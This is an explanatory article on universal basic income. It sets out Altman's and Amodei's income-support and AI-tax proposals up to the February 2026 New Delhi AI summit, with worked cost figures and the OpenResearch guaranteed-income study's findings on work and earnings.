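# Altman, Amodei and universal basic income at the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026

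## Universal basic income, the summit and the two companies

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, gave keynotes at the international AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Both warned of economic disruption. Altman also listed "new forms of social contracts", or what citizens, employers and the state owe one another, among the questions he could not yet answer. Neither man mentioned universal basic income in his keynote, according to Digital Watch's transcripts, *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) and *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), though Altman had promoted the idea on other occasions.

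### What a universal basic income is

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, or every adult, with no means test and no requirement to work or show willingness to work. The usual definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, whose *About basic income* lists five features: the payment is periodic, made in cash, paid to individuals, universal and unconditional. This excludes one-off grants, food parcels, vouchers and payments to households.

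Torry (2024) points out in *Basic Income* that the definition sets no amount. It also does not settle who counts as "all" or how often "periodic" is. A payment of fifty dollars a month would qualify, and so would one large enough to live on, though the two would be very different policies for someone who has just lost a salary.

Several other schemes are often called universal basic income. A guaranteed income also provides regular cash without a work requirement, but only to a selected group, typically people below some income threshold. Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* distinguishes the two on this basis. Unemployment insurance goes to people who have lost a job, normally for a limited time and on condition that they look for another, so it presupposes that there is another job to find. Under a negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman championed in the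 1960s, people above a set income pay tax, and people below it receive money from the tax authority, with larger payments to those who earn less.

A UBI and a negative income tax look very different but can leave people with exactly the same after-tax income. The economist Greg Mankiw devised a comparison that York works through for four incomes in *Illustrating How a UBI and Means-Tested Transfers Can Be Equivalent*. In one country, everyone receives $1,000 a month and pays a flat 20% tax on all earnings. The other country has no universal payment. People earning under $60,000 a year receive 20% of the gap between their earnings and $60,000, and people earning more pay 20% of the excess.

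| Yearly earnings | UBI received | Flat tax paid | Under the negative income tax | Net income in both countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | receives $6,000 | $36,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | neither pays nor receives | $60,000 |
| $90,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | pays $6,000 | $84,000 |

Under either system, someone who earns *y* dollars has a net income of 0.8*y* + 12,000 dollars and keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar, so the incentive to work is the same too. But the gross sums differ. Across these four people, the UBI costs $48,000 and the flat tax raises $36,000, while the negative income tax pays out $18,000 and collects $6,000. Either way, the state pays out $12,000 more than it collects. A figure for the cost of a UBI is therefore incomplete without the taxes that come with it.

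Timing also matters in practice, because a person who loses a job is already receiving a UBI, while a negative income tax can't make up for the lost income until the authorities learn of the drop, which could take many months if they assess income yearly.

A UBI would also change who receives public money. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) compares various UBI designs with existing American programmes. It finds that a UBI would send a much larger share of transfers to households with no children, elderly members or disabled members, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones. A UBI large enough to increase what poor families now receive would be "enormously expensive". This is a serious objection to UBI as a remedy for poverty, but a weaker one to UBI as a remedy for automation, because a collapse in wages would leave nothing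 for working-age people who have no other claim on the state.

The Stanford Basic Income Lab traces universal basic income back to Thomas Paine, who in 1797 proposed a lump sum for every citizen at adulthood, and to the Belgian socialist Joseph Charlier, who in 1848 proposed a regular income he called a "territorial dividend". Both men believed that everyone has a claim on wealth that people produced together or inherited from earlier generations. In the United States, Martin Luther King Jr. took up a version in the 1960s, but interest then faded until about 2016. The Lab attributes the revival mainly to fear of automation and says that many of the new advocates were in or around Silicon Valley.

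### From automation to income support

According to an opinion piece in The Manila Times (2026), Altman advocates a UBI because most adults depend on what they earn from work, so machines that outperformed people at nearly everything could deprive billions of their livelihoods.

Cheaper machines can raise demand for labour as well as lower it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each of which an employer can give to a person or a machine. In their account, summarised in NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), automation lowers demand for labour by displacing people from some tasks, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Technology also creates new tasks. The internet, for example, reduced the need for corporate librarians but created work for search engine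 optimisers. In the United States, new tasks made up for lost ones between 1947 and 1987, and total pay per head grew by 2.5% a year. From 1987 to 2017, displacement far outpaced the creation of new tasks, and pay growth fell to 1.33% a year.

In this framework, automation always reduces the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite official figures showing that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Economists attribute that fall partly to globalisation, weaker unions, the market power of large firms and an ageing population, as well as to automation.

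Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of output falls, provided output grows enough to make up the difference. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 150 and the labour share drops from 60% to 35%, workers receive 52.5, an eighth less than before. If the share drops only to 45%, they receive 67.5, an eighth more than before.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the decline in the labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it made each hour of work more productive. They also estimate that a further decline would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. But their data stop before generative AI, and their result assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because dominant firms are using their market power, they expect wages to fall too. They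 accept that some workers could lose outright even if average wages rise, and that inequality would grow because a small minority owns most capital.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models who those losers might be by dividing workers into three groups. In the model, wages rise faster than the economy for people who help to build AI or work alongside it. Wages keep pace with the economy for workers in other production whom AI neither replaces nor assists. Workers whom AI can replace become poorer in absolute terms, because employers won't pay them more than AI costs for the same work. This happens however few of them lose their jobs, so unemployment figures alone could miss most of the damage.

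The limiting case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle in such an economy. No employer would pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same job, so that cost caps wages while output keeps growing with the supply of chips and data centres. If people's work is measured by the computing needed to replicate it, labour's share of national income can be no larger than people's share of the combined computing supplied by people and machines. Once machines supply nine times as much as people, wages make up at most a tenth of national income, and that fraction tends to zero as machines multiply.

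Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn more. The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs, and it could fail if the zone had to compete with data centres for land and energy. The result also applies only to workers as a group. If the pace of automation depends on better algorithms, an individual's wage can drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task that made their skill scarce. Restrepo names two ways to share the gains: a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

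Paying for either gets harder as the need grows, because rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. A 30% tax on wages brings in 18% of national output when wages make up 60% of that output, and 6% when they make up 20%. The central problem in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) is that AI may erode the tax base just when the case for redistribution is strongest. They would rely on consumption taxes instead, and would have governments buy stakes in AI early through public wealth funds, which are state-held investments whose returns go to citizens. They add that none of this is certain, since people may still want things made or done by other people.

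Restrepo discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. According to the disclosure that accompanies Korinek and Lockwood, Korinek has an unpaid seat on the same council, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Anyone can check the derivations in both works, so the link to Anthropic matters more for the choice of scenario than for the results.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes this scenario. It argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell steeply and stayed down for years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers find other work. The forty years after 1947 are good evidence for that view, and the thirty after 1987 are weaker evidence. Neither period involved machines that might learn the new tasks as quickly as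 people do, and the two sides disagree mainly about how much that difference matters.

The best policy also depends on which of them is right. If displaced workers find new jobs within a year or two, unemployment insurance and retraining cover most of the loss at a fraction of the cost. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job, would cover more of it. A permanent payment to everyone makes sense as a response to AI only if the loss of earning power is widespread and lasting. In that case, requiring recipients to look for work would serve little purpose. Even then, Korinek and Lockwood note, there is disagreement over whether transfers should be unconditional or reward people for working.

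### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. It was the first in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The summits' focus had shifted away from safety. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration and none in the New Delhi declaration. The hosts in New Delhi wanted to discuss using AI in farming, health and education. About 600,000 people attended, along with 22 heads of state or government.

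The New Delhi declaration was not binding, and a side agreement mattered more for jobs. Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, partly so that governments can study the effect on work. The agreement included no money for displaced workers. The money at the summit was going to AI and related technology, in which India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

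### OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). From 2014 to 2019 he was also president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups. Y Combinator began testing basic income in Oakland, California, in 2016. OpenAI is best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Amodei worked there before co-founding Anthropic in 2021, which makes the competing model Claude. Their rivalry was visible in New Delhi, where Fortune (2026) reported an awkward moment between the two when Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited 13 technology leaders to join hands on stage.

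Both companies had business interests in India. Altman told the audience that more than 100 million people there use ChatGPT every week, over a third of them students, and that India was the fastest-growing market for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI also agreed to be the first customer of the data centre business of TCS, an Indian technology services company. Nolan reported that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, and Outlook Business' *India Is a Critical Testing Ground for AI, Says Anthropic CEO* described sharply rising usage and revenue. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru the same week. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* reports that OpenAI formed a partnership with Tata and Anthropic with Infosys, both large Indian business groups.

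Both companies sell the technology that would displace workers, and both need governments and the public to let them keep selling it. Their leaders therefore have a reason to sound concerned about workers, and to favour remedies that compensate people afterwards and leave the technology alone. Warning that AI will soon outdo most people at most work also promotes the product to investors and corporate customers. But frightening people about their jobs invites regulation, and a basic income large enough to replace wages would need new tax revenue, for which AI companies would be an obvious target. Commercial interest therefore does not predict a single position on UBI, but it is a reason to judge a proposal's seriousness more by how it would be funded, and what share AI companies would pay, than by the warning that comes with it.

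## What Altman and Amodei had proposed before the summit, 2016 to January 2026

By the time of the summit, Altman had been writing about basic income for ten years, and Amodei had been voicing doubts about it for nearly two years. Both had also suggested ways to raise money from AI companies. Only Altman's 2021 proposal included enough figures to calculate what each person would receive.

### Altman's call for a study

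In January 2016, while running Y Combinator, Altman posted a short call for research, *Basic Income*, on the firm's website. He wanted to hire one researcher for five years to run a study that would give a group of Americans enough money to live on, with no conditions. He was fairly confident that a basic income would eventually exist on a national scale, as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great wealth. But he saw little data on how people would respond to one, including whether they would sit around playing video games, or whether they would achieve more once they no longer feared going hungry and create more economic value than they received.

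Altman also had moral reasons. He thought equality of opportunity was impossible without some kind of guaranteed income, and he expected people fifty years later to find it ridiculous that society had used the fear of hunger as a motivator.

Altman was proposing a study, so he didn't have to explain how a country would pay for a national scheme. He also left the effect on the cost of living out of scope. The study couldn't have measured that effect, since giving cash to a few thousand people doesn't change rents the way giving it to everyone might. He was flexible about the design, and suggested choosing some participants at random and others because they were talented and driven but came from poor backgrounds. The second group would have been a poor guide to what most people do with free money.

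In 2016, Altman was arguing for basic income as a permanent income for people whose jobs had gone for good. He was also arguing for it with a more modest aim, describing it in a tweet quoted in Freelancers Union's *Y Combinator launches basic income project in Oakland, CA* (2016) as "a cushion and a smooth transition to the jobs of the future".

In May 2016 he announced in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* that Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science, would direct the research. More than 1,000 people had applied for the job. The project started with the Oakland pilot and grew to more than 3,000 participants, who received between $50 and $1,000 a month, TechSpot reported. Since the money went to a selected group, this was a guaranteed income and not a UBI. The results did not appear until 2024.

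### The American Equity Fund

In March 2021, Altman proposed a plan for the whole country in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). The title refers to the decades in which computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman expected AI to make most other things cheaper too, because labour is a large part of what they cost, and to shift economic power from workers to owners. He thought progressive income taxes had not dealt with inequality very well and would work much worse once many jobs created little economic value. So he wanted to tax capital and give every adult citizen a share of it.

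Under the proposal, each company above a certain valuation would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value every year. Owners of private land would pay the fund 2.5% of the land's value every year, in dollars. The fund would distribute dollars and shares annually to every citizen over 18, who could use them however they liked.

Altman estimated that American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, not counting buildings. He assumed that both would double within ten years and that the tax would reduce their value by 15%. That gives a taxable value of ($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 = $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on this would raise $3.4 trillion a year, about as much as the federal government collected from all sources in 2020. Split among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each, which Altman gave as about $13,500. The official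 poverty line for a single person was $12,880 in 2021, so in that year's prices the payment would have barely met his 2016 standard of enough to live on.

Most of that result depends on asset prices doubling, as the same sum with other assumptions shows.

| Assumptions | Taxable value | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's own | $136 trillion | $13,600 |
| Companies double in value, land does not | $110.5 trillion | $11,050 |
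| Neither doubles | $68 trillion | $6,800 |
| Both double, but the tax cuts values by a third | $107 trillion | $10,700 |

Altman based the doubling of company values on their average growth over the past century. He acknowledged that he was assuming land values would grow faster than they had in the past. He expected this because land is one of the few assets in fixed supply.

The 15% loss looks too small. If a plot of land costs $100,000 and earns $5,000 a year in rent, a buyer who wants to keep a 5% return after paying a permanent 2.5% tax will offer only about $66,700, a third less. Altman did expect values to recover within a few years, but the assumption that values double already includes any recovery from general growth.

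Only part of the $13,600 annual payment to each adult would be cash. The land tax would provide that part, about $5,100 or $425 a month, and companies would supply the other $8,500 in shares. People could sell the shares, but would get less for them if the market fell. Under BIEN's definition, which requires cash, the scheme is partly a basic income and partly a public wealth fund that distributes its shares.

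Paying in shares has the advantage of taking no cash out of a growing company. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because their portion shrinks each year. After ten years of giving up 2.5% annually, a company's original owners would hold about 78% of it. Altman preferred this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them offshore, and because citizens who owned shares would want the companies to do well.

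He anticipated that companies might try to avoid the tax by moving abroad or staying private. He suggested taxing companies that moved abroad according to how much of their revenue came from America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years and settle it later. He was more worried that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, but he offered no remedy. He wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate so that voters could not keep awarding themselves larger payments. People could not sell or borrow against their future payments.

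Altman proposed starting with low rates and reaching 2.5% only once the economy had grown by 50%. By his account, growth of that size had most recently taken 13 years. The economy would have to grow by an average of a little over 4% a year for the full payment to arrive within a decade, and he thought AI would make it grow much faster than that.

Altman also expected $13,500 to buy far more in ten years than it did in 2021, because AI would make goods and services cheap. He conceded that redistribution alone wouldn't work if housing, healthcare and higher education kept getting more expensive, yet his plan counted on land doubling in price. Higher land prices would fund larger payments, but they would probably also raise rents for many recipients.

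Altman called the bargain a "new social contract", with a minimum income for everyone and no cap on anyone's. He thanked Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, and Jack Clark, among others, for reading drafts. Both co-founded Anthropic that year. In April 2026, OpenAI returned to a similar idea, proposing a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start (Fortune, 2026).

### World and universal basic compute

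Altman also co-founded a private project, Worldcoin, which launched publicly in 2023 and later shortened its name to World. It scans people's irises to confirm that each account belongs to a different person, and it has given many of those who sign up some of its own cryptocurrency. Its founders said that it might eventually show a path to a UBI funded by AI. Any worldwide payment would need a way to stop people from claiming twice, and World was a serious attempt to provide one. It had no comparable solution for funding, because a token is worth only what somebody else will pay for it and World had no claim on the profits of AI companies.

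By May 2024 Altman was having second thoughts about cash. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him telling the All-In podcast that giving people money would not solve every problem and certainly would not make them happy, though it might help them help themselves. He wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute". Everyone would receive a share of the computing capacity behind GPT-7, a model OpenAI had not built, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research. For Altman, the appeal was that each person would own "part of the productivity", a phrase quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

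TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further detail, and the idea's value to a person without a job would depend on the details. A fixed amount of computing loses value every year as chips improve, while a fixed share of a growing total might hold its value or gain. A fixed share would also come close to the public ownership of computing power that Restrepo suggested. In either case, people with rent to pay would have to sell their allotment, and the price would drop if most of them sold at once. Altman also did not say who would provide the capacity. OpenAI would bear the cost if it gave the capacity away, but would gain an enormous customer if governments bought it for their citizens.

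Altman still thought a UBI had benefits in 2024. He was also trying out the idea of universal basic compute in conversation, but he gave no amount, source of funding or body to run it. The Equity Fund proposal had been more specific on all three.

Altman was even vaguer in October 2025, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen asked how OpenAI was planning for a world in which the American government took stakes in companies, as it had in the chipmaker Intel. Altman said he saw a significant probability that the social contract would have to change a lot, but "I don't know what that will look like." He could imagine the government getting more involved, but said OpenAI tried to work with capitalism as it was. He also said he had almost no fear that people would run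 out of meaningful things to do.

Elsewhere in the interview he said that OpenAI would make very capable AI cheap, abundant and easy to use, and that people would work out how to improve the world with it. He expected the gains from using AI well to be "surprisingly widely distributed". This theory requires no tax or fund, because people share in AI's wealth by using it. But it offers little to the people the 2021 essay was meant to protect, those whose skills an employer can now buy for less from a machine.

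### Amodei's doubts about basic income

Amodei had reservations about UBI from the start. Thubron reported in *Anthropic CEO says a universal basic income isn’t enough to address AI* that by mid-2024 Amodei was saying it would not be enough. In remarks quoted by the news site Observer, he said society would have to reorganise the whole economy in the long run, and he worried that "if the technology goes fast, we'll have to figure it out fast".

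In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a mostly optimistic essay about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and government. It ended with a section on work and meaning. He thought meaning was the easier problem, because people enjoy plenty of things that they aren't the best at and that nobody pays them for. He thought it would be harder to work out how people would support themselves.

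In the short term, Amodei expected comparative advantage to keep people employed. Under this principle, people can earn a living from whatever they do relatively well, even if somebody else does everything better. He argued that if AI takes over 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and can expand until it employs almost everyone again. He thought this might hold even slightly after AI matched the most capable people, provided that AI remained expensive or inefficient at some tasks. But in the long run he expected AI to become so good and so cheap that people could no longer rely on comparative advantage to earn a living.

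Amodei did not know what would replace wages. A large UBI was one possibility, but he suspected it would be "only a small part of a solution". He also imagined an economy in which AI systems would give people resources based on some judgement of what deserved rewarding, and one that ran on Whuffie, a reputation-based currency from a Cory Doctorow novel. He thought people might also stay economically useful in some way economists had not foreseen. Amodei said his brevity was a sign that he lacked clear answers, and he gave neither a size for the UBI nor a way to fund it.

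Amodei did not explain in the essay why a large UBI would fall short, but a remark he made the following year suggests one reason. He told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create. A monthly payment could replace a worker's wages but not the ability to strike, and people who live on it depend on whoever has the power to cut it.

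### The token tax

That interview, published in May 2025, made Amodei the best-known forecaster of white-collar unemployment. He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The previous October, he had expected the short term to be fairly comfortable for workers. He now thought that AI companies and politicians were playing down the danger, and that medicine and the economy could quite possibly advance spectacularly while a fifth of people had no job.

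The forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to know whether it is correct. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics had seen no material rise in American unemployment caused by AI.

Along with the warning, Amodei floated a "token tax" as a remedy. Each time someone paid to use an AI model, perhaps 3% of the company's revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it "in some way". Amodei acknowledged that this was against his financial interest. He did not say who would receive the money, or on what conditions, so a UBI was only one of many possible uses. In *Tax the Bots*, Andrew Yang, who had run for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, cited Amodei's support for taxing AI and suggested using the revenue for a UBI, among other things.

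Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. Raising $1 trillion in a single year at 3% would require more than $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than the annual output of the United States. In January 2026 Amodei imagined AI developers, chipmakers and software companies eventually earning a combined total of around $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on all of it would raise $90 billion a year, or $360 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's calculation. That would pay for a lot of retraining but fall far short of replacing wages.

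A later research paper, *Token Taxes*, works out how governments might collect such a levy. They would charge it at the point of sale, on each use of a model. To check companies' figures, auditors would first test a model from outside and would inspect its workings only if they had to. One advantage is that the tax would raise money where people use AI rather than where companies host it, so a country with many users and few AI companies of its own would receive a share.

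Amodei came closest to endorsing public income support in September 2025, at a Washington event that Axios covered in *Washington's next big debate* (2025). He suspected that the government would have to "step in, especially during a period of transition, and provide for people", and again suggested taxing AI companies. This could equally mean a UBI or longer unemployment benefits, though the emphasis on a transition suggests the latter. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, disagreed at the same event, saying that people and private companies would adapt better than advocates of government help assumed.

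### Anthropic's list of policies

The following month Anthropic published nine policy ideas, mostly from outside economists and researchers, in *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025). It sorted them by how badly AI might disrupt the labour market.

| Disruption | Policy ideas |
|---|---|
| Almost any, including mild | Grants to employers for training; tax changes that favour retraining staff; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power supply |
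| Moderate: measurable pay cuts and job losses | Assistance for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing or tokens |
| Fast: dramatic job losses and growing inequality | Public wealth funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; new levies such as a low-rate tax on business wealth |

The list does not include UBI, even for the worst case. The wealth funds are the closest idea to it, since they could give citizens a stake in AI's returns. Anthropic said the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions, so the list is better evidence of what the company wanted people to discuss than of what it would support.

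Sorting policies by the severity of disruption they suit is appealing when nobody knows how severe it will be, but much depends on noticing in time which scenario has arrived. Anthropic put faster permits for data centres, which would help it directly, among the policies worth pursuing in almost any scenario, and reserved taxes on AI use for scenarios in which wages and jobs have measurably suffered. It did say that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profit.

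Oren Cass and Abigail Ball of the think tank American Compass suggested paying employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning proposed a fund to help workers who lose their jobs to automation, modelled on an American programme for people who lose theirs to foreign trade. The fund might start at about $700 million a year and would grow with the number of displaced workers, possibly with money from a tax on the AI revenue of the most valuable companies. At 10% unemployment, the bottom of Amodei's range, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and the initial $700 million would come to $41 each.

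The list also included a refinement of the token tax from Korinek and Lockwood. They argued that taxing tokens sold to people might work well while people did most of the consuming. If AI systems became major consumers of resources, governments might do better to tax computing hardware, though this would discourage some investment. The token tax that Amodei had floated might therefore suit only the earlier part of the transition he was predicting.

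### Davos and *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei repeated his forecast in January 2026 at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that economists had not yet found any discernible effect of AI on jobs. According to the forum's transcript, Amodei agreed that there had been none when he made the prediction, but thought he could now see the beginnings of one in software. He expected Anthropic itself to need fewer junior and mid-level staff at some point. He said that labour markets do adapt, but feared that AI would overwhelm their ability to do so within one to five years. He saw some role for government and did not mention any income payment.

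Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI, on 26 January, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei began the essay's section on jobs with the history of farming. Machines first made farmers more productive, which raised their wages. Even when machines did 90% of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the rest. Farm jobs disappeared in large numbers only when machines could do nearly everything, and by then people could move to factories and later to offices.

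He gave four reasons to expect something worse this time. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It can do so many kinds of mental work that someone who loses a job in finance may find similar jobs in law and consulting gone too, along with any new jobs that would normally replace them. It also seems to be affecting less able workers first and more able ones later, which could leave people of lower intellectual ability without other work to move to, because ability is much harder to change than a profession. Finally, developers find the gaps in what a model can do and train the next one to fill them, so people may not keep the remaining 10% of a job for long.

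The final reason undercuts Amodei's 2024 argument that the remaining 10% would keep almost everyone employed. He had also become more sceptical about comparative advantage. If AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even the small cost of arranging a trade with that person may exceed what the trade is worth. He still accepted that the labour market might eventually recover, but said he would bet strongly against things going as smoothly as before.

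Amodei first proposed collecting better data on which jobs AI was displacing. He wanted AI companies to steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff rather than the same amount with fewer. He said employers should try to move people to other roles and, in a far richer world, might keep paying them long after their work had stopped having economic value. He also called on the wealthy to give more away, noting that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. But he thought a problem this large would ultimately require government action, and that the natural response was progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He warned billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

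Paying employees who are no longer needed is like a basic income in that they would receive money without working. But it would reach only people who already had a job, mainly at companies that AI had made rich. A graduate who never got an entry-level job would receive nothing, and Amodei had said those jobs were most at risk.

The section on jobs does not mention UBI, and the tax proposal was less specific than the 3% Amodei had suggested eight months earlier. He described all five measures as ways to buy time. He hoped that by the time AI could do everything, people would be able to use it to redesign markets to work for everyone.

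### On the eve of the summit

Neither man arrived in New Delhi with a current proposal for a UBI. Altman had been associated with the idea for longer and more closely. His 2016 call for research was entirely about UBI, and the Equity Fund would have put much of the idea into practice. By 2024 he was looking for something better than cash, and by October 2025 he was predicting a new social contract without saying what would be in it. Amodei considered UBI insufficient from the beginning, and by January 2026 he no longer included it in his published remedies. His proposals had come to consistently include higher taxes on the winners, but he had not committed to how governments should spend the money.

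The choice of tax also matters more than either man's enthusiasm for redistribution. In the same January essay, Amodei imagined AI and related companies worth about $30 trillion in total. Altman's 2.5% levy on company value would raise $750 billion a year from them, or $3,000 for each American adult. That is more than eight times what the 3% token tax would raise from their revenue.

They also meant different things by "social contract". In 2021 Altman used it for a minimum income for everyone, with no limit on how rich anyone could become. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei used it for the understanding that underlies democracy, which he thought might fail if the economy no longer needed most people. He also worried about the size of the largest fortunes in their own right, which a UBI would limit only if the taxes funding it did. In June 2026, four months after the summit, Anthropic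 did include basic income among its options for unprecedented unemployment, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

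## What experiments with regular cash payments had found by early 2026

In July 2024 researchers published the first findings on work from the study Altman had called for in 2016, and they revised those findings in September 2025. By the summit, his questions had answers, at least for poorer Americans who receive $1,000 a month for three years. Trials in Kenya and Germany had more encouraging results, but their participants were very different and were paid in different ways.

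### The OpenResearch study

OpenResearch, which grew out of the Y Combinator project, ran the American study with university economists, and Altman helped to fund it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the study's design and its effects on work.

To join, people had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Participants lived in 19 counties in northern Texas and northern Illinois, including the areas around Dallas and Chicago. The organisers left out people in subsidised housing and households receiving federal disability benefits because they might have lost that help by taking the cash. Most participants had answered a letter that promised only "$50 or more" a month.

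The researchers first drew 3,000 people from the eligible applicants, weighting the draw towards the poorest. All 3,000 received $50 a month while enrolment continued, until October 2020. A second draw then gave each of them a one-in-three chance of receiving $1,000 a month for three years, starting that November. The other 2,000 stayed on $50, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. The long enrolment period also let the researchers see who tended not to respond, so they could spread those people evenly between the two groups. These measures seem to have worked, because 96% of participants answered the last main survey.

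The average participant lived in a household of three with an income of about $29,900 a year. The $1,000 payments raised that income by about 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job. Nobody had to work, look for work or take part in the research to keep receiving the money.

### What happened to work and earnings

About 59 of every 100 people who received $1,000 a month had a job, while 63 would have had one if they had received $50 a month. The ranges in this table are calculated from the standard errors that Vivalt and colleagues report, and each has roughly a 95% chance of covering the true effect.

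| Outcome | Average on $50 a month | Effect of $1,000 a month | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | −3.9 points | −7.2 to −0.6 |
| Participant's hours per week | 30.3 | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.1 |
| Participant's and partner's hours per week | 40.7 | −2.4 | −3.9 to −0.9 |
| Participant's wages per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Household spending per month | $4,139 | +$306 | +$212 to +$400 |

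Before rounding, the drop is 1.37 hours a week, or 82 minutes. That is 4.5% of the average week of 30.3 hours, which counts people without jobs as working zero, and 3.4% of a 40-hour week. The 82 minutes is an average, and not everyone cut their hours by that much. If 3.9 people in every 100 give up a 40-hour job, average hours across the 100 fall by 1.56, which is enough to explain the whole drop. Low-paid jobs seldom let people choose their hours, and 44% of the participants who had jobs at the start wanted to work more or less than they did.

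People on $1,000 a month received $950 a month more than the others, or $11,400 a year. Their income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents per extra dollar, including the drop in wages and small declines in other income. Partners and other adults in the household also earned less. The household's total income, not counting the payments, fell by about $3,300 a year, or 29 cents per extra dollar, which left it about $8,100 a year better off.

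The estimated fall in employment is 2.2 points from surveys alone, 6.6 from employers' records alone and 3.9 from the two combined. OpenResearch's web page on the study, *NBER Working Paper*, gives earlier figures of 2.0 points and $1,500 a year. Employers' records miss most gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it. The researchers suggest that the surveys may understate the fall, since recipients came to think worse of people who don't work and may have been reluctant to admit that they weren't working.

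Recipients spent the freed time mainly on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. When they were out of work, they stayed out for an average of 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 for the other group. They were more likely to be looking for a job, but they seem to have sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the other group's 5.5.

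Vivalt and colleagues compared 35 measures of job quality and found no improvement, though advocates had hoped the payments would let people hold out for better jobs. They could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 60 cents. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the increase in the number who did was too small to distinguish from chance. People in their twenties may have studied a little more, though this too could be chance.

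The employment gap widened over most of the three years, then narrowed as the payments neared their end and people looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, a smaller gap remained, but it was no longer statistically significant. So there is little evidence so far that the payments drew people out of work permanently.

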